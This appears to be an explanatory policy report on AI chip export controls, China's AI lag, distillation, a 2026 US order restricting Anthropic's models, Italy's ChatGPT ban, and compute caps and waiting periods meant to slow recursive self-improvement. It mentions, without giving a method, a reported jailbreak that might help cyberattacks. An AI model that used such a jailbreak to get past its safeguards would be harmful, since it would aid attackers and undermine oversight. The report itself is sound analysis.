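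Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 calls the rule a "regulatory disaster" but describes only a decision not to enforce it and a plan to rescind it. In May 2026, the bureau was still issuing guidance on which of the rule's requirements it would not enforce, so the text apparently stayed in the regulations for at least a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

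The caps never limited anyone's purchases, so they provide no evidence about how such a rule would affect research. At most, they unsettled investment plans for four months.

### Sales to China in 2026

Policy towards China has both tightened and loosened. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Chinese companies had previously bought without a licence. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the much stronger H200 and similar chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

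To get a licence to sell to China, exporters must certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order. They may ship China no more than half as many units of a product as they ship to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.

The bureau expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review than under a presumption of refusal. This is a rare official estimate of how many applications a rule had deterred. The DEA's records on Schedule I research lack such a figure.

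The main policies in early December 2026 were as follows:

| Buyer | Chips | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| Company in China | H200 class or weaker | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| Company in China | Stronger than the H200 class | Presumed refusal |
| Foreign branch of a Chinese company | Controlled AI chips | Presumed refusal |
| Data centre in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Advanced AI chips | Licence required since November |
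| Most buyers in allied countries | Advanced AI chips | Usually no licence |

In January 2026 the American rule on the H200 became a restriction short of a ban, but few chips reached China. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August. In November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

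By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large companies had received about 10,000 each. The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would work out to $4,000 per chip, when such chips usually cost tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of the stored chips were not part of those sales or the estimate is too high.

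Chinese buyers of the H200 therefore need permission from two governments, as importers of LSD do under the 1971 drug treaty. January 2026 is also unsuitable as a date for a before-and-after comparison, because one government loosened its rule while the other tightened its own.

Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy, as long as the chips were in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and exporters must now check who owns or controls their customers. The rule also created the new licences for the five countries in the table, where the Commerce Department saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence.

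### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability score. On that measure, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In spring 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat several recent American models on some tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American cushion might have collapsed. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, disagreed, after calculating how long before Kimi K3 an American model had first performed as well:

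| Estimate | Period or model | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's method | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The last two rows describe the same model, so the choice of tests can change the estimate by a factor of three or more. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short programming problems and to tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and Kimi K3 was good at these. But on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it did worse than an American model seven months older. The estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months is therefore the better guide to general ability, though it relied on preliminary results.

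Percentages are even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 10% to 15% over the year before May 2026 and at 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet China Daily, gave about 3% in October. A gap of 3% could represent a few weeks' work or most of a year's, depending on how hard the last few points are to gain.

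All these estimates compare public models. American companies had stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap wider. The trend may also be reversing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

None of this evidence measures the effect of the controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it cannot show whether the gap widened when they were introduced. A steady seven-month lag could mean that the controls had no effect or, equally, that they stopped China from catching up.

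### Evidence that chip shortages slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers have trained their models with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used about a fifth as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 32 months earlier. Yet its capability score fell between those of two OpenAI models from April 2025. Moonshot was therefore only about seven months behind in capability, despite being more than two and a half years behind in training compute. It must have made up the difference with better methods, better data or the use of other models. With more chips, it could presumably have applied the same methods on a larger scale.

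National totals show a similar imbalance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China had 15%. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and it counted machines by location, so chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia counted towards Malaysia's total. The American share would have been large even without controls, because American companies were spending much more than Chinese ones.

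Chinese developers complain of chip shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was getting advanced chips, not money. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Such remarks can be excuses or appeals for government help. In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than its closed rivals because it was trained with less compute. This is more convincing because the company was admitting a weakness in its own product.

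The controls plausibly contributed to at least one delay. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, so Beijing shares the responsibility. But without the American restrictions, officials would have had less reason to push for a switch, and DeepSeek would have had better chips to fall back on.

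Chinese companies have also worked hard to get around the controls, which they would be unlikely to do if they had enough chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. American prosecutors have charged three people in a smuggling case involving an alleged $2.5 billion of servers. If these figures are even roughly right, the observed gap reflects controls that were widely evaded, and tighter ones might have slowed Chinese developers more.

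### Chinese chips and leaner models

Critics argue that the controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese-made chips already dominated the market when the first H200s arrived. A Chinese company that buys American chips has to consider whether the US government will cut off the supply again, as it did with the H20. That risk gives even a company satisfied with American chips a reason to support a worse domestic product. Export limits on encryption in American browsers gave the German company Brokat a similar opportunity.

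Buyers from outside China are hedging too. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes two chipmakers from allied countries that have tested Chinese manufacturing equipment for their factories in China. Neither had decided to use it on a large scale, so they were preparing for a possible switch more than replacing their current suppliers.

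Domestic output was small at first. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would be three times as many, and each is more powerful than Huawei's best chip of 2025. By refusing them, the Chinese government seems to have accepted slower AI development now in return for a stronger chip industry later. Domestic output has presumably grown since then, but Chinese chipmakers' dominant share of the market does not prove that they can meet demand, because the best foreign chips are largely absent.

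It is also unclear how much of the Chinese chip industry exists because of the controls. Huawei announced its first AI chips in 2018, four years before the American rule, and the Chinese government was already subsidising semiconductors. The controls increased demand for Chinese chips but also restricted the equipment needed to make them, so their net effect on output could be negative.

There is a stronger case that the controls spurred better methods. DW reports that the limits on high-end chips led Chinese companies to concentrate on open models built with "good enough" technology, and Bloomberg Intelligence describes their approach as leaner and more efficient. A chip shortage gives engineers a reason to save compute. However, efficient models are also cheaper to run, so Chinese companies would have wanted them anyway. These companies also publish many of their methods, which American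 developers can then use on larger machines. Even if the controls sped up algorithmic progress, they may not have narrowed the gap between Chinese and American developers.

### Distillation as another explanation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves some of the compute and experiments that the stronger model's developer needed, but it works only if somebody else has already built a stronger model. Distillation could therefore explain both how Chinese developers stayed close behind with so few chips and why they did not take the lead.

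On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models for building competing ones.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official's account suits a government that wants to show its chip controls are working, because it attributes the narrower gap to something else. Chinese developers have an interest in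 playing down the role of distillation.

Scaling01 looked for the effect in test results and found that the leading Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would several other causes that scaling01 lists: it is easier to follow a path others have found, developers may train for the best-known tests, and the comparison picked out the two Chinese companies that were improving fastest.

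If distillation does account for much of the progress, the gap between models understates the effect of the chip controls, because Chinese developers would be further behind if they had to build models alone. But the controls may also have encouraged distillation, since a company short of compute has more to gain from copying.

If American companies blocked distillation effectively and the gap widened, that would suggest distillation had helped narrow it. But the effects of a crackdown will be hard to separate from those of the chip controls, because the November rule on renting chips abroad came only ten weeks after the advisory. Ahmed mentions both policies in reporting a nine-month gap.

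### Longer waits for buyers in allied countries

The best-known figure on slow licences comes from Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (10 April 2026). According to the version in TTNews, licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, twice the 38 days of fiscal year 2023. So the slowdown reported in 2026 had already happened by the first half of 2025.

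The two figures are also not comparable. An industry association got the 76-day figure from its own members, while the 38-day figure is the official average for all goods and destinations. An unnamed person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that chips for allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on an American blacklist. If so, the 76-day figure applies to unusual sales, not to a typical purchase by a Canadian or Japanese AI company.

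The official average rose from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) blamed the bureau's current leadership for the 24-day increase, but 22 of those days had been added by 2024, before that leadership took over.

The average covers only applications that the bureau finished processing, so it leaves out any that are still pending, and the system may have worked less well in 2025 than in 2024. The bureau lost nearly a fifth of its licensing and rulemaking staff, and according to Bloomberg it suspended all licensing for a time in early 2025. It processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023, though companies had also applied less often. A survey by the US-China Business Council (2026) found applications that had been pending for one to two years.

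CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports much longer waits than the official average. The think tank surveyed technology exporters in early 2026 and received 31 usable responses. More than half reported average waits of over 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. Companies that sold mainly to China waited a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, of which there were only seven. Industry associations that want faster licences distributed the survey, and firms with bad experiences had more reason to answer.

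Neither Bloomberg nor CSIS measured the effect on research. CSIS asked about sales, and 54% of respondents said they had lost business because of delays. Some of the customers they lost will have bought similar products from a competitor and lost little time. Others may have continued to train models on the chips they already had, since a licence applies to a shipment, not to each training run. A buyer who can predict the wait can order early. The delay to research is therefore probably shorter than the delay to the shipment, except for new companies that have no chips yet.

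The new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil may allow a better test. Researchers could compare AI development in those countries with that in similar countries the rule left out, before and after November 2026. They would need to separate local developers from Chinese companies renting data centres there, because the rule is supposed to stop the Chinese companies and only inconvenience everyone else.

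## Government orders and waiting periods applied to AI models

Under US export law, chip licences restrict the hardware that AI developers can buy. On 12 June 2026 the United States applied the same law to two finished models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from all its customers. The order lasted 18 days and restricted who could use the models, but not the training of new ones. Nobody appears to have measured its effect on research. The closest case with data is Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which reduced programmers' output modestly at most. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted short, voluntary delays that apply to research.

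### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on a Friday evening and took effect immediately. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

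The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June a second letter let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence, but it did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted both controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. In exchange, the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

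The order formally required licences, but it took effect before Anthropic had time to apply for them, so at first it worked as a ban. Some restrictions remained after the order ended. In early July, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to its international partners, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

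In a milder case, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it to vetted partners first. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A scheme like this can postpone a release, but the developer already has the model and can use it in the meantime.

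### Whether using a model counts as an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the department relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Export regulations also let the Bureau of Industry and Security inform a particular company that it needs a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials had often sent such "is-informed" letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

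Both powers concern exports, and the models were running on servers in the United States. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users see its answers but never its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat this as a release of technology. The government could argue that foreign companies can distil the model by training their own on its answers. However, the regulations exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes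 work out the original code from it.

The legal case was stronger for Anthropic's own foreign employees, at least those who worked directly with the weights. The order covered them even if they lived in the United States. The letter of 26 June let them use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, but the restriction on Fable 5 lasted until the end of the month.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it had. Developers therefore still have to allow for another such order, even though the restriction has ended.

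### How much research the order could have delayed

The licence requirement applied to two named models that Anthropic had already trained. It did not limit the company's compute, stop a training run or prevent foreign employees from working on a successor with other tools. Any delay to frontier research would have come indirectly, from restricted use of the two models, since developers now use their best models to help build the next ones.

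A rough upper limit on that delay is nine days. In November the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Losing all AI help for 18 days would therefore have cut the company to about half speed and put it about nine days behind. The real delay must have been much shorter, because Anthropic still had its older models and the order did not apply to American staff. AI help was probably also worth less in June than in November.

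Anthropic could measure the order's effect better than any outsider. If its American employees kept using the models while their foreign colleagues could not, it could compare the two groups' work before, during and after the order. The comparison might understate the loss, since the Americans could have run the models for their colleagues.

Customers' losses are just as poorly documented. The lawsuit shows that at least one firm thought the interruption was worth challenging, and for two weeks organisations that defend computer networks lost access to what Anthropic called its strongest cybersecurity model. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many customers switched to another company or came back afterwards. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to develop its own AI. Their reaction shows a motive for moving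 work elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that any work moved.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023. OpenAI cut off users in Italy for four weeks, until it had addressed the concerns. Economists compared Italian programmers with those in similar countries, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

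*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software in the first two working days after the country's ChatGPT ban. But releases are rare, with about a 2% chance per programmer per day, and broader measures of output showed no significant change.

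A larger analysis by the same economists replaced that paper. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found no significant overall effect on output, though Italians resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, then followed programmers for 16 weeks and did find a loss:

| Study | Programmers | Period | Change in Italy during the ban |
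|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | First two working days | Releases about 50% less likely, for those with an affiliation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and four after the ban began | No significant overall change in output |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | 6.4% less output |

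The last two results are compatible. The 2024 paper recorded whether a programmer did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted every contribution. A programmer who made four changes a day instead of five would look the same by the first measure and 20% less productive by the second. A fall of 6.4% over 20 working days equals about 1.3 days of work.

The studies disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days without ChatGPT, perhaps because its wrong answers had been wasting their time. Bonabi and colleagues found that access to ChatGPT raised beginners' productivity the most. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper classed anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, which would include veteran programmers who signed up late. Its result also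 faded within days, so the longer study by Bonabi and colleagues is the better guide.

Many Italians tried to get around the ban as soon as it began. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Searches returned to normal over the next few days, presumably because people had found a VPN. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that disguises a user's location, was about 9% higher that week. Many employers forbid such tools, so workers may have had more trouble getting around the ban than people at home.

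Anthropic switched Fable 5 off everywhere in 2026, so its users could not have regained access with a VPN and had to choose another model. The Italian percentages are also a poor guide to what researchers would lose today, because ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it and GitHub's programming assistant stayed available. The 6.4% figure also measures how much code people wrote, most of it presumably routine, rather than how much frontier research they did.

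### The EU AI Act and the timing of releases

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. For the most capable models, they must also assess serious risks, report incidents and protect those models from theft. They do not need a regulator's approval before a training run.

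These duties apply to developers that put a model on the European market. A company that finds them burdensome can train the model as planned, sell it elsewhere and launch in Europe later. The Act is therefore more likely to delay European releases than to delay training, but it is unclear whether it has done either.

Comparing American and European launch dates before and after August 2025 would help show whether the AI Act delays launches, but data protection law can also make European launches later. Italy's ban, for example, was based on privacy rules that predate the AI Act. Fable 5 returned to Europe and the United States on the same day in July 2026, but it was already on sale before the order, so its return is weak evidence about new models. A delay to training would be harder to detect, since companies seldom publish their planned start dates.

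### The waiting periods of November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments and companies to slow AI development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The essay proposes legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has already taken. Three of the measures are delays:

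| Measure | Status | Length | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to Anthropic's next model | Voluntary, under way | At least six weeks, until January | One pretraining run |
| Wait at Anthropic after each new frontier model | Voluntary experiment | 14 days | Use of that model in capabilities research |
| Wait required by law | Proposal | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | Use of a much stronger model to improve later ones |

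Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of a training run. Anthropic postponed it from November to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The company says the extra time has already helped it fix more than 18,000 security issues.

The two waits are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then speed up the next round. Amodei does not think AI can yet build its successor without people, but expects it may soon be able to. Under the proposed law, an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

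The wait after each model could matter more than the longer delay to pretraining, because it recurs. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and all its capabilities research stops during each wait. By the earlier formula for repeated delays, a 14-day wait would cut progress by about 10%, a 60-day wait by a third and a 90-day wait by 43%. These are upper limits, since researchers would keep working with the previous model, which may be only slightly worse.

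Research also continues while the pretraining run is on hold. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both can be right, because a delay can make one company fall behind its rivals while barely slowing the field.

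### Critics of the waiting periods

Some critics think the waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, argue that the proposal would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in an earlier essay.

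Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, along with limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. He thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he considers an international agreement necessary. By the estimates in the previous section, Chinese models trail by four to eight months, so a four-month delay in the United States alone could use up much of that lead. But if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, slower American progress would slow them too.

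Amodei's version of the law covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Lifland assumes that the rule would cover every small improvement, but calls this assumption generous.

Other critics, on both the left and the right, suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the proposed rules.

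The charge of self-interest fits some parts of the plan better than others. Amodei also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. A large company can spread these costs over far more revenue than a small one, and the studies of medical devices found that lighter rules helped small and inexperienced firms most. But if the law covered only the most capable models, it would not apply to most small firms. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would most burden the companies with the strongest models and give their rivals time to catch up.

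*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why AI companies needed the government's approval to slow down. Anthropic showed in November that a company can slow down on its own, but it adopted a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A law would ease that pressure among American companies by making them all wait, but it would not bind their Chinese rivals.

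## Estimates of how far compute limits and delays slow AI progress

Nobody has measured what a cap on compute or a compulsory wait does to AI research, so the estimates come from records of past inventions and from mathematical models. They range from a few days to several years, and the longest come from a model in which growth in compute slows. Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to slow progress by only two or three days. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants AI development to slow down, estimate that a strict cap on research compute would postpone the stage at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year. Such a cap would take away most of the compute that research uses, while Anthropic's delay leaves nearly all of its research running.

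### How much compute new methods need

If researchers can find better methods on small machines, a limit on compute will do little to stop algorithmic progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the computing operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted the combined speed of the chips used.

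Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design most language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run, though some need many chips at once. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36, as would a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

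However, compute requirements are growing. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will need about 10²⁴ operations and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap that would have been harmless in 2018 could therefore be a serious obstacle by then.

Published papers also leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale, so developers used more compute than Barnett could count. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would have used compute more sparingly. More seriously, the count gives every innovation the same weight, although a few may account for most of the progress.

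Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced that gain. They trained small models with and without individual innovations, and most of the innovations changed efficiency by less than a factor of two.

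They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. At a low level of performance the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, and at a higher level about one twenty-ninth. Extending those trends to the compute budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute levels |
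|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| All other innovations they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The benefit of the first two changes grows with compute, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer with very small budgets would have gained only about 20-fold over the same period, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies for a decade.

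These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by the standards of 2023, and a small error in the trend would greatly change the 352-fold figure. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is also 6.5 times as large as the study's total, a gap that better training data might explain. The study stops in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

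Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". They disagree with Barnett less than this suggests, because Barnett estimated the compute needed to invent a method, while they estimated how much benefit the method brings. The Transformer fits both accounts. Its inventors needed only eight chips, but its advantage over the older design was many times larger for a company with a frontier budget. A compute limit might therefore allow most of the inventions while removing most of the benefit. For example, a Chinese developer short of chips can read about a new method as soon as anyone else but still gain less from it.

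Gundlach and colleagues also argue that a cap would cause researchers to miss some inventions, since a method that has an advantage only at large scale may look mediocre in a small test. This is plausible, but their main example, the Transformer, does not support it, because the Transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in the small tests.

### Replacing compute with researchers

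A company that runs short of compute might hire more researchers, or use AI models as researchers, to design better experiments. Whether this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra research labour can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however much labour the company adds.

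Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used the relationship

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute. As compute became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of about 2.6, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

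But the experiments that matter may be those run at close to the scale of the largest models, and these have become more expensive as the models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

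Even if σ is high, a company couldn't get around every kind of compute cap by using AI agents as researchers, because the agents run on chips too. If a rule limited only training runs, the company could use its remaining chips for research. A cap on all the compute used for research, including the compute that runs AI agents, would limit both the experiments and the agents.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates compute for experiments, for training and for running models, and adds human labour and data. Any of these can become the bottleneck if the others can't replace it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on human labour. In its model, technical progress gets more AI research out of each chip and also reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Extra AI labour is of limited use while people remain essential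 to some tasks, so reducing that share can keep progress going when more research per chip would not be enough. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it cannot show how a compute cap would affect research done by AI.

The best direct evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and says AI's own research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company that can keep adding chips also might never encounter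 the bottleneck that a compute cap would create.

### Slower growth in compute

METR tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Compute grew steadily too, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if compute growth slowed. Their model has two equations:

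Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A the quality of the algorithms, C the compute used for training and E the compute used for experiments. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. In the long run, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

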